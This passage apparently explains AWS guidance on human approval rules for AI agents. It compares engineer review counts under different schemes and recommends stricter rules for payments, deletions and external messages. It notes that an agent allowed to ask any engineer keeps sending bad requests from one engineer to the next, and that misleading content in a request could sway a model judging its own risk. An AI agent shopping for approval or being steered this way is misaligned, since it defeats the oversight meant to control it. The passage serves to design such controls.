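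Stricter rules can also take more of the engineers' time. When 99% of requests are good, two assigned engineers carry out an average of 1.9 reviews per request if the second sees only what the first has approved. The average is 1.1 if the agent can ask any of the five engineers. When half of the requests are bad, letting the agent ask any of the five takes more reviews than assigning two, because an agent that keeps asking sends the bad requests to engineer after engineer.

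AWS therefore suggests setting approval rules according to risk. Agents could read data without asking, make low-risk changes with one approval, and face stricter rules for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. AWS also advises against letting a language model decide the level of risk by itself, since misleading material in the request could influence it. For the database example, a sensible rule would send the deletion request to Asha, or to a substitute chosen in advance if she is away, and require a second assigned engineer to approve it too if there is no tested way to restore the table.
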